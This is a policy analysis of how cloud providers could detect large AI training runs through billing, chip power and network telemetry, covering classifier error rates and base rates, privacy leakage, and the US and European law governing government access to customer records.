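A time limit would remove some of these false alarms. If the provider counted only the past 12 months, a customer would need to use an average of about 8,000 H100s to reach the threshold, and the chatbot company would fall below it. To remove more false alarms, the provider would have to work out which chips were training models and which were serving users, which it can seldom do from the invoice alone.

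Even a perfectly accurate total of training compute would not include inference, the computing used to run a trained model. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, and anyone can download a capable open model and run thousands of copies. Egan and Heim deliberately left inference out of their scheme, although they thought governments might want to oversee it later. A capacity limit already covers inference, but it also covers a great many companies that are just serving their customers.

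### How many developers exceed the thresholds

In December 2023, Heim and Egan estimated that fewer than a dozen developers were training models at around the scale of 10^26 operations, and they thought that threshold excluded every existing model. The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above that level.

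The count must be higher by now, and it will probably keep rising quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. These are 90 percent ranges, and their width suggests that the forecasts are very uncertain.

The number of developers matters more for customer checks than the number of models. It is also much smaller, because one company may release several large models a year. Even 148 models might come from only a few dozen companies. A provider could thoroughly identify all of these companies without asking anything of its other customers.

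The leading developers rarely publish how much computing they use, so outsiders have to estimate most of these figures. This lack of data is one of the better arguments for metering. A regulator that could see a few providers' totals could replace much of the guesswork about rented chips, and it would need to know the names of only the largest customers.

### Whether to lower the thresholds

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better training methods had halved the computing needed for a language model of a given quality about every eight months, though they thought the halving time could be anywhere from five to 14 months.

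Pellworth's four-week block is about 1/200 of a run of 10^26 operations. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model halves every eight months, Pellworth could train the equivalent of today's 10^26-operation model in a little over five years. Epoch AI's range of halving times puts this between three and nine years. A regulator that wanted to keep track of everyone who could build such a model would have to lower the threshold to Pellworth's level by then, and the provider would have to investigate Pellworth, a 20-person company that translates medical records.

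The argument for doing so is that a dangerous model is no safer when it costs less to train. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, the danger remains whether training it cost $200 million or $1 million, and many more people can afford $1 million.

Egan and Heim wanted the government to review the threshold as training became more efficient. They also give a reason to raise it, which is that society may get better at coping with what the models can do. The largest developers usually reach a new capability first. If the government learns about it from them, companies and public agencies have some years to fix vulnerable software or tighten controls on dangerous materials before small developers catch up. A threshold that rises with the largest training runs would also keep the number of affected developers manageable. Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 models a year to fall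 within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, with little change through 2028.

Even a falling threshold would miss some models that pose risks. Egan and Heim point out that some small, specialized models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and that covering all models would produce too much information to be useful. They would deal with the risks from small models in other ways.

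Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A government that wants early warning of new capabilities should let it rise, because the warning will come from the few developers with the most compute. A rising threshold won't keep a known capability away from particular buyers, since they can wait until the capability needs less compute than the threshold. A falling threshold can, but only for a few years before it covers thousands of ordinary businesses. By then, a determined buyer may need so few chips that it can own them and never appear in a cloud provider's records.

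## Inferring what a customer is running

The same bill could come from one giant training run, a dozen small ones or a busy chatbot. A provider can tell them apart without opening the customer's files by examining telemetry, such as how much power the chips draw and how much data they exchange. This method, which researchers call workload classification, works well in experiments on a few chips, but if a provider applied it to every account, most of the customers it flagged would be flagged wrongly.

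### How training looks from outside

The size of a customer's order is the first clue to what the customer is running. Heim and colleagues note that providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes charge for it.

Telemetry also reveals the timing of the work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides each training step into three phases. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions from a batch of examples. In the backward pass, the software works out how much each weight contributed to the errors, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The optimizer update then changes the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

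In a large run, the chips go through these phases together. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that no chip can start the next step until all of them have finished their share of the current one and combined their results. While the chips exchange results, they do little calculating and their power use falls sharply. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI data centers, reports a drop of 80 percent within milliseconds for an H100.

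When thousands of chips work in step, the pulse in their power use can be detected outside the building. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a year of grid measurements by the Virginia utility Dominion contained a regular cycle of about 0.4 hertz, or one every two and a half seconds. Engineers first mistook it for a grid stability problem. The same kind of run looks steady when its power use is averaged over several minutes, because the chips return to full load after each pause and keep running for weeks.

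Inference is more irregular. The chips draw a lot of power while the model processes a user's prompt, less while it generates the answer, and sit idle when there are no requests. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes chips switching rapidly among these states in a pattern that depends on traffic.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), numerical precision is an unreliable way to tell training from inference. The test assumes that training needs more precise numbers, but developers have trained large models, such as DeepSeek's V3, at low precision.

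### Building a classifier

Heim and colleagues outline how a provider could build a classifier. The provider would first list the few hardware configurations on which a customer could efficiently train a leading model. It would then run or simulate known programs on each one and record the telemetry, labeling each recording with what the machines were doing. From these examples it could write simple rules by hand or train a machine-learning model. Several of the experiments below use a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the readings to reach a classification, and the forest outputs the most common one.

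Suppose AWS wanted to classify the work of Pellworth, the fictional Dublin company with 512 chips, and took nine readings from each chip every second, or 4,608 in total. Software would condense each half-minute of readings into summary figures, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rises and falls. The classifier would use these figures to estimate the probability that the chips are training a model, for instance 0.97.

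AWS would still have to choose how probable training must be before it acts. A low cutoff catches nearly every training run but flags more customers who are doing something else. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) expect a regulator looking for secret training to prefer a low cutoff and a cloud company to prefer a high one.

A workload correctly classified as training may still be too small to report. The provider also has to work out which chips belong to the same job. Suppose a customer has used 70 million H100 chip-hours, enough for a run of 10^26 operations. If the classifier attributes 40 million of them to inference and 30 million to three equal training jobs, the largest job comes to only about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. Classification can therefore clear customers as well as incriminate them, and clearing them is probably its best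 use.

### The experiments

Supercomputer centers tried to infer what their users were running before governments took an interest, because some users abuse expensive machines. In 2014, researchers used a National Science Foundation supercomputer to mine cryptocurrency. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, attached a single power sensor to a rack of 36 machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and ran 12 scientific test programs on it, 50 times each. Their classifier used only the rack's electric current, and for some programs up to 97 percent of its identifications were correct. It performed worse when several programs shared the rack.

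In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released readings from 3,430 labeled jobs on an MIT supercomputer and invited others to identify which of 26 neural-network designs each job used. Their best method was 93 percent accurate with one minute of chip readings from the middle of each job, but only 82 percent accurate with the first minute, possibly because many programs start by loading data in much the same way.

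Both studies dealt with users who were not trying to hide anything, and neither separated training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari did separate the two, on nine models of Nvidia chip ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. They recorded 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as rendering video and mining cryptocurrency. Their nine readings include power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is, and taking them once a second does not noticeably slow the customer's work.

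The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It caught 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of the nine chip models and tested it on ordinary programs running on the ninth, its accuracy stayed above 99 percent. A provider might therefore not have to retrain the classifier for every new generation of chips.

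Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of activity, including idling. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and everything else with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The optimizer update was especially recognizable because the power draw briefly dips, probably because this step depends more on the speed of the chip's memory than on calculation.

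An external sensor is useful to a government that does not trust a data center's owner, since the owner could falsify readings from its own software. A cloud provider monitoring its customers has less need for one because it controls the building's power meters and network.

The experiment closest to a working cloud used network logs rather than chip readings. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), a team that included engineers from Huawei Cloud, investigated why customers' training jobs slowed down on a large commercial platform. The platform's network switches log the start time, source, destination, size and duration of each transfer between machines, but not its contents.

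Chips in different training jobs do not need to exchange data, so the software puts any two chips that do into the same group. It then merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines. Using one minute of records from 2,880 chips, it found 19 separate training jobs, and the customers, who were teams inside the company, confirmed the result. For five jobs of 1,024 chips each, it also correctly identified how the developers had divided the model and data among the chips. In another test, it reconstructed the timing of the training steps to within 0.3 percent.

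### What the experiments leave out

The platform in Jiang and colleagues' study is for training language models, so their software didn't have to distinguish training from other workloads. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had to make that distinction, but only on machines with at most eight chips. Nobody seems to have published a test on thousands of chips with customers who might be running anything.

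Researchers also tend to run the test programs themselves, which Heim and colleagues warn makes the software more uniform than it would be among real customers. Rahman and Tajdari's results are fairly reassuring, since an early version of their classifier averaged 97.6 percent on ordinary programs left out of its training. But a classifier with a high average could still get one common program wrong every time.

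The power pulses of a training run can also disappear for innocent reasons. Sudden swings in demand can destabilize the power grid and damage equipment, so data centers are trying to smooth them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that does this by drawing extra power, which completely removed the pulses on one large training cluster. EasyRider smooths the power supplied to each rack, so the swings no longer reach the grid, but a sensor on the chips inside would still detect them. A classifier that relies on power readings has to account for this smoothing, while one that relies on network traffic is less affected.

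Reinforcement learning already combines training and inference, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to separate as their technical designs converge. None of these experiments tested whether a recommender system can be told apart from a language model either, which an operator relying on the exemption in the 2026 export rule might want to know.

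Customers can also disguise training deliberately. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest tests, the person hiding the training had studied how the classifier worked, and the classifier caught between 43 and 87 percent of the training when the disguise was new to it. But the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so the same work would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. That would add $90 million or more to the cost of a $229 million run. These figures come from a single chip, so they are only a rough guide to a large cluster, but they suggest that disguise is more attractive for small runs than for the very large ones that most rules are about.

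### Can providers see what customers do?

In April 2024, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition told the Commerce Department that providers "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads", and so could not know or report when a customer was training an AI model. The US-China Business Council likewise wrote in its *Comment on BIS IaaS KYC Rules* (2024) that providers generally cannot see customers' workloads, for reasons of privacy and security. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), a joint letter from several industry associations, said more narrowly that providers do not readily have access to facts such as a customer's training or cybersecurity practices.

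Heim and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a month earlier. The providers they interviewed often already used telemetry to understand what customers were running and to improve their services accordingly. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research based on such data.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. If "workload" means the customer's code and data, the trade groups are right, and Heim and colleagues agree with them. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025), a paper on energy use that is not part of the dispute, likewise says in a footnote that cloud operators have limited visibility into the algorithms on their systems. The 2024 training report also required some information that telemetry could not have supplied, such as a customer's history of security breaches.

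Jiang and colleagues provide the best evidence on what remains, and it supports both sides. Before they built their system, the platform's engineers knew which machines each customer rented but not how many jobs they were running or which machines each job used. That is close to what the coalition described. But the engineers already had the switch records and lacked the software to interpret them. One minute of those records was enough to reveal the jobs.

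So the coalition was wrong to say that providers have no way of knowing, at least for providers that run thousands of AI chips. The claim is more plausible for the coalition's own members, most of which are small or medium-sized companies such as web hosts and domain registrars. Few of them are likely to have clusters that could train a leading model, or staff who could interpret the readings from one. The claim may also have been accurate about practice in 2024, since Jiang and colleagues' system went into use only that October.

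Heim and colleagues' position is best supported for large training runs and large-scale inference, and they claimed little beyond those cases. Unlike methods based on the network or the power supply, Rahman and Tajdari's method needs readings from inside the machines, which only some providers collect.

The coalition proposed letting providers rely on customers' certifications about their AI models. Heim and colleagues also want customers to declare what they are running, but the provider would compare the declaration with its telemetry and follow up if the classifier was unsure. This seems a reasonable compromise, because customers can explain unusual programs in advance and the provider doesn't have to rely on the declaration alone.

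### Twenty runs among 100,000 accounts

A classifier that is right 98 or 99 percent of the time can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, and 20 of them are training models large enough to report. Its classifier catches 95 percent of those 20 (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99 percent of the rest (its specificity). It would flag 19 reportable accounts and about 1,000 others.

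The test catches 19 of the 20 real runs. It also flags 1 percent of the other 99,980 accounts, which is about 1,000 innocent customers. If the provider reports everyone the test flags, the government receives 1,019 names, of which fewer than 2 percent belong on the list. Judging a test by its accuracy without considering how rare its target is is known in statistics as the base-rate fallacy.

If the provider first uses its billing records to pick out the 200 largest accounts, and these include all 20 reportable runs, the test again catches 19 but wrongly flags only about two of the other 180 customers. The table repeats the calculation with the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, as if their classifier were looking for reportable runs.

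| Test | Accounts tested | Real runs flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 100,000 | 19 | about 1,000 | 2% |
| 95% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 200 | 19 | about 2 | about 90% |
| Rahman and Tajdari's rates | 100,000 | about 20 | about 3,060 | 0.6% |
| Rahman and Tajdari's rates | 200 | about 20 | 5 or 6 | 78% |

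Most of the improvement in the list comes from the first step, in which the provider picks out its largest customers using only its invoices. It then never has to analyze the telemetry of the other 99,800. In its comment on the 2024 proposal, the software trade group BSA asked Commerce for a similar limit, under which the reporting duty would apply only to customers with access to a very large, defined amount of computing, such as 10^26 operations.

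The example makes the classifier look more useful than it would be, because many of the 180 innocent companies will be training models too small to report. A test that recognizes training will correctly flag these companies too, so the provider also has to measure the size of each job to tell which models are large enough to report.

Repeated testing also produces many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's error rates are for half-minute samples, and a day contains 2,880 of them. At a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, an innocent customer would trigger about 88 alarms a day. The provider could remove random errors by waiting until most samples over several days agreed, but this would not help a customer whose legitimate program always resembles training. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high, given what could happen to a customer wrongly reported to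 a regulator. A person needs to review the few flagged accounts, and probably phone the customer, before the provider reports anything to a government.

### What telemetry gives away

Rahman and Tajdari's readings contain no code, data or weights, which is why the two call them privacy-preserving. That may be enough for the individuals who work at a customer, but telemetry can still reveal a good deal that the firm would rather keep secret.

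Jiang and colleagues could see how many training jobs a customer was running, how many chips each job used, how long each step took and how the developers had spread the model across the machines. Developers work hard on this arrangement because a better one makes training cheaper. Jiang and colleagues say customers usually decline to share these settings with the platform, but the researchers' system recovers some of them to fix slow networks.

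A rival could learn still more by watching usage over time. If a company runs one training job on 20,000 chips for three months and the job then ends, a new model is probably on the way. If the job stops and restarts several times, the project may be in trouble. The inference load shows how popular a product is and when people use it. A cloud provider that competes with its customer already has these readings.

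Telemetry can also give clues about the model itself. Tang and colleagues could usually recognize a neural network's design, but only if it was one of 26 they already knew. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used much finer measurements of physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and even its weights. A provider that only wants to know whether a customer is training doesn't need such detail, since Gargiulo and Kulp's own classifier did almost as well with only one in every 256 of their measurements.

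### Reading the content

A classifier might be unable to distinguish Pellworth's medical translator from a model of the same size that writes malicious software. Only the code, the training data or the model's outputs would show the difference.

Reading a developer's code and data could also show whether it had trained a model on dangerous biological data. But as with a recommender system's data, this would also expose trade secrets and other people's records. Heim and colleagues call direct access to customers' code and data an unacceptable way to check compliance.

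Confidential computing would block such access in the hardware. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose memory the provider's staff and software cannot read. Nvidia's H100 has one, as do many data center processors from Intel and AMD. Before sending anything sensitive, the customer asks the hardware for an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software has loaded. If the statement matches what the customer expects, the customer sends the key that unlocks the data, and only the protected area can use that key.

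Companies already sell versions of this for inference, where it can protect the model's weights from the cloud operator and users' prompts from the model's owner. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that publishes which versions of the model and its software it has approved, so that outsiders can verify them. Large training runs are harder to protect this way because thousands of chips must exchange data quickly. Heim and colleagues also hope customers could use the same hardware to prove selected facts about a run while keeping the rest hidden.

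If Pellworth trained its model this way, AWS could not read the patients' records, the code or the finished weights, even if an employee wanted to or a government ordered it to. AWS would still know that Pellworth had rented 512 chips for four weeks, because it has to send a bill. It would also supply the electricity and carry the traffic between the machines, so it could measure both. Encryption hides what a message contains but not when it was sent or roughly how big it was, and Jiang and colleagues needed little more than that. Depending on the hardware, AWS might lose some readings from inside the machines, but it could probably still tell that Pellworth was training a model.

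## How customer records reach governments

Confidential computing would keep Pellworth's patient records from anyone who demands data from AWS, but it would not protect AWS's own records about the company. A government can obtain those records by requiring regular reports, inspecting the provider's files, serving a legal order in a particular case, or using its intelligence powers. The table shows the usual position in the United States.

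| Route | Who decides | Judge's role | Is the customer told? | Can officials reuse the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory report | The regulator, in advance, for a whole class of customers | None, unless someone challenges the rule | Not necessarily | Usually, unless the rule or another law forbids it |
| Inspection of records | The agency | In most industries, the provider must be able to seek independent review before it complies | Not necessarily | Depends on the law behind the inspection |
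| Subpoena, court order or warrant | Investigators, case by case | Approves orders and warrants, but not usually subpoenas | Often only if the provider chooses to | Often |
| Section 702 surveillance | Intelligence agencies | A special court approves the procedures, but not each target | No | Yes, under rules the court approves |

### What the Constitution protects

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant from a judge. But the amendment applies only if officials have conducted a "search", and it is often unclear whether getting records from a company counts as one.

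In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his checks and deposit slips. He had given the information to the bank and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended this reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, to the phone numbers a person dials.

The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned a week of location records from a phone company. The Court held that the police had conducted a search by obtaining the records, because they reveal far more than a bank deposit slip and people can't easily avoid creating them.

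The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a Virginia credit union, police used a warrant to ask Google which phones had been within 150 meters of it. Google supplied anonymous records for 19 users, then more detail on nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The Court held six to three that this was a search, although the records covered only two hours and Chatrie had turned on the feature that produced them. It compared the records to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

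Justice Alito objected in his dissent that bank records can be just as revealing, since card payments show which doctors people visit and which causes they support. The majority did not really answer this, and *Miller* remains good law. *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), an analysis by WilmerHale, a law firm that filed a brief in the case, predicts that courts will be more likely to protect data that users treat as their own or that reveals their personal activities.

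On that reasoning, Pellworth's code and patient records have the strongest claim to protection, while its name, invoices and payment details have the weakest because they resemble the bank records in *Miller*.

It is less clear whether the Fourth Amendment protects the access log, because several years of entries could show when Pellworth's administrator worked late and when she traveled. Since *Carpenter*, federal appeals courts have still let police obtain IP addresses without a warrant, but those cases mostly involved identifying an unknown user, not tracking a known one for years. If a court did protect the log, taking even one day of entries would probably be a search, because *Chatrie* rejected an exception for short extracts.

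Courts have not settled how to treat telemetry either. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that Naperville, Illinois, conducted a search when it recorded households' electricity use every 15 minutes, because the readings could reveal what people did at home. The court found the search reasonable, partly because the city was not looking for crimes. Power readings from rented chips also reveal what Pellworth is doing, but a court would probably protect them less because they concern a business using someone else's building.

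Pellworth may have no Fourth Amendment rights, because it is an Irish company. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not cover American agents' search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. The Court has not decided whether a foreign company has rights in files it keeps on a server in Virginia. The training report proposed in 2024 would have covered only foreign customers, so an American provider asserting its own rights would have had the best chance of challenging it.

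### Subpoenas, court orders and warrants

The Stored Communications Act, part of a 1986 federal law on electronic privacy, gives cloud customers some protection that does not depend on the Constitution. It restricts what certain companies may disclose. According to a U.S. House of Representatives report, these include companies offering the public "computer storage or processing", which describes AWS well.

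The act divides a customer's data into content and records. Investigators generally need a warrant for content, which means showing a judge probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The 1986 text allows orders with a lower standard for some stored files, but federal investigators have generally used warrants since an appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution protects stored email. For most records, a judge must find specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation. Detailed usage data and telemetry probably fall into this group.

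Investigators need only a subpoena to get basic subscriber information, and a prosecutor or agency can often issue one without asking a judge. This information covers the customer's name, address, phone number, session times, network addresses and means of payment, including the card number. It closely matches the identity file that the 2024 proposal would have required, except that it leaves out the names of beneficial owners. Most of the data that the proposal would have added to providers' files would therefore have been among the easiest for investigators to get.

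The government does not have to tell Pellworth that it has obtained such records. AWS may tell Pellworth, unless a court has ordered it not to.

The act also generally bars providers from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government, with exceptions for emergencies, the customer's consent and protecting the provider's own property. This may be one reason Gottheimer's Cloud Security Act would let providers report suspected misuse.

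But the ban on volunteering records does not stop a provider from selling them to another private company, which could resell them to the government. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress in November to close this "data broker loophole". Other privacy laws or the provider's own contracts might prevent the first sale.

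### Mandatory reports

The leading case on mandatory reports is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), a challenge to the Bank Secrecy Act. The Supreme Court upheld banks' duty to keep customer records, reasoning that recordkeeping was not in itself a search because the government still needed legal process to see the records. It also upheld their duty to report cash transactions, because the duty covered only unusually large transactions in which the bank took part.

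The Court did not decide whether the reports violated depositors' own rights, because none of the depositors who sued had said they made transactions that had to be reported. Justice Powell, who was in the majority, warned that a significant extension of the reporting duty would raise substantial constitutional questions. Two years later, however, *Miller* left depositors with few grounds for a challenge.

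The proposed training report resembles a bank report in that it concerns very large commercial transactions to which the provider is a party. A court would probably accept a requirement to report the customer's name, the payment details and the estimated number of operations. The access log is more doubtful after *Chatrie*. The questions about security practices and past breaches are also more doubtful, because the provider would have to get much of that information from the customer, whereas a bank reports a deposit it has handled itself.

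A rule that ordered providers to classify every customer's workload would also raise a Fourth Amendment problem, because the amendment can apply to a private company that searches on the government's behalf, as Justice Gorsuch pointed out in *Chatrie*. If AWS had to analyze Pellworth's telemetry for signs of a reportable run, the search might take place before AWS sent anything to Commerce. The 2024 proposal did not include such an order.

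The training report might also conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which contains no general exception for routine reports to a regulator. Commerce could reply that the emergency-powers act underlying its proposal lets the president demand information about foreign transactions. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition doubted that this act allowed Commerce to regulate the transmission of information. No court has ruled on either point. A provider could avoid conflict with the Stored Communications Act by having customers consent to reporting in their contracts, but a customer that needs thousands of chips may have little choice about signing.

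US law does little to restrict what officials may later do with a foreigner's details. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how federal agencies share records about individuals, but it mainly protects US citizens and permanent residents. It would not have covered most of the people named in training reports.

### Inspecting identity files

Under the 2024 proposal, most identity files would have stayed with the provider until an official asked for them. Los Angeles once had a similar arrangement for hotels. The city required them to record guests' names, addresses, vehicles and payment details, and to show the register to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months.

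In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because hotel owners could be punished for refusing a demand without first being able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review it. Hotels still had to keep the registers.

If Commerce fined a provider for refusing to hand over Pellworth's file immediately, the fine would probably be unlawful for the same reason. Commerce could avoid this problem by issuing an administrative subpoena, which an agency writes itself but the recipient can challenge before complying. This would protect Pellworth only modestly, because the right in *Patel* belonged to the hotels, not their guests. AWS might challenge a subpoena for the records of a customer that spends $2 million, but a small web host has little reason to hire a lawyer for one that pays $5 a month.

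The Court allows inspections without a warrant or prior review in a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, if the law sets adequate limits. It refused to add hotels, partly because they pose no clear and significant risk to public welfare. A government that considers large AI models dangerous would argue that renting out thousands of AI chips poses such a risk. That argument would be much weaker for ordinary web hosting, which the 2024 identity checks also covered.

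*Patel* did not decide whether an agency could demand every customer's file at once, but a 2019 case involved a similar demand. New York City had passed a law requiring Airbnb and similar platforms to send it monthly data on their hosts. A federal judge blocked the law before it took effect, finding that the platforms were likely to win their Fourth Amendment challenge. The judge was troubled by the scale of the demand and the lack of suspicion about particular hosts.

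If other courts followed this approach, a monthly transfer of all foreign customers' identity files would be hard to defend. A report on the 20 largest training runs would be easier to defend because it would cover few customers and be closely tied to its purpose. But the Airbnb ruling came from a trial court at an early stage of the case and does not bind other courts.

### Surveillance under Section 702

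Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target. As the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit their procedures to a special court, which can approve them for up to a year. The government can then direct providers to help it target non-Americans it reasonably believes are abroad.

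The agencies must expect to obtain foreign intelligence from a target, but they do not have to suspect the target of a crime. Foreign intelligence includes information about foreign powers or territories that relates to US national security. A Chinese developer training a leading model could plausibly qualify as a target, but a 20-person company translating medical records seems less likely to. Officials estimate that there were 349,823 targets in 2025.

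Intelligence agencies designate surveillance targets by their email addresses and phone numbers. The Commerce Department would have received both in a training report. If it had passed the report to an intelligence agency, the agency would have had much of what it needed to start collecting a foreign developer's communications.

*Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, an overview by the privacy group EPIC, notes that the court does not tell targets about an order or let them appear before it. Providers may challenge directives, but Pellworth would not know there was anything to challenge.

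Section 702 already covered large cloud companies before Congress renewed it in 2024, because the U.S. Code's definition of a provider included companies offering remote computing services. The definition did not cover everyone with access to the equipment, and in 2022 a court ruled for a company that had resisted a directive. Haska (2024) writes that an appeals court agreed and noted that Congress could update the law. The published opinions do not name the company, but the New York Times reported that it was a data center for cloud computing.

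In April 2024, Congress expanded the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. The change matters most for companies like YTL, the landlord of the data center in Johor. If such a company supplied only the building and electricity for a data center in Virginia, the government might be able to compel its help because its staff could reach a tenant's machines.

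In testimony for the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy group, Goitein said the definition's new wording covered a "dizzying range" of American companies and organizations. The Justice Department told senators in 2024 that it would apply the wording only to the type of service in the court case. That promise limits how the department applies the law without changing the law. A Senate bill would narrow the definition.

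Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives remain valid until they expire, and that the court reportedly approved a new one-year authorization in March. The Brennan Center calculates that this authorization will expire on March 17, 2027. After that, without a new law, the government would generally need an individual court order and probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent, which very few cloud customers would be.

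Congress may restore the program before then. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described an effort to attach it to the annual defense bill. As of mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

Agencies can also use the collected data for purposes beyond the original one. The 2024 law requires procedures that let them search the data when vetting any foreigner being processed for travel to the United States. If Pellworth's founder applied for a visa, officials could search for her name in messages they had collected while targeting someone else.

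The main dispute in Congress is about searches for Americans. The FBI ran 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. A federal trial court ruled in 2025 that they generally need a warrant, but it let prosecutors keep the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith. PCLOB, the federal board that reviews surveillance programs for their effect on civil liberties, concluded in 2026 that the program was highly valuable and had robust safeguards. Civil liberties groups want Congress to require a warrant for searches for Americans, which would not directly protect Pellworth.

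### Keeping everyone's records in Europe

European courts have been less willing than American ones to let governments make companies keep records on everybody. A 2006 EU directive made phone and internet companies store data on who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) because it covered practically the whole population without requiring any link to serious crime. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court held that national governments could not impose such general retention to fight crime either.

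The court has since allowed several exceptions. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it permitted general retention for a limited period when a country faces a serious national security threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. It also let governments require companies to keep customers' civil identities, and to keep IP addresses for a limited time to fight serious crime. But the same judgment barred general retention of personal data by hosting companies, which resemble cloud providers more than phone companies do.

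The name and address requirements in a European version of the 2024 identity checks would therefore have a fair chance of being upheld in court. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, reached a similar result in *Breyer v. Germany* (2020). It upheld a German law requiring phone companies to record the identities of prepaid SIM card buyers, partly because the data was limited and revealed little about anyone's communications.

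The access log would again be the part most open to legal challenge. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice allowed governments to make companies keep everyone's IP addresses, even to investigate less serious offenses, if the companies store them strictly apart from other data so that nobody can draw detailed conclusions about a person's life. The American proposal would have put the log in the same file as the customer's name and payment details. A European government could fix this by requiring providers to store the log separately and delete it sooner.

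These cases do not settle how courts would treat a training report. They mostly concern data about large numbers of people, while a report on a few companies' training runs might contain the personal details of only a handful of directors and employees.

### American demands for European data

American courts can obtain data stored in Dublin, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers subject to US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they keep it. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French approval, though he said this had not happened.

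The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can prohibit a company from handing over personal data that a foreign government demands. Under Article 48, a foreign order for such data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, although the GDPR may allow the transfer on other grounds. If an American court demanded the founder's account records, AWS could be held in contempt in the United States for refusing or fined in Europe for complying.

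The CLOUD Act gives providers a specific way to challenge some orders when the customer's country has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. No such agreement covers Ireland, so to challenge an order for an Irish customer's records, AWS would have to rely on a judge's general willingness to consider foreign law.

When the Department of Commerce wrote the 2024 proposal, it recognized that its rules could conflict with foreign data-protection law. Some commenters had asked it not to disrupt talks on data transfers, while others wanted rules that would help American investigators get domain-name records that had become harder to obtain under the GDPR. Commerce answered that its rules should be compatible with foreign obligations, because the information was either unprotected or covered by "relevant exemptions". It did not name the exemptions in that reply. Providers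 would have needed a more specific answer, because a duty under American law does not by itself give a company a legal basis for processing data under the GDPR.

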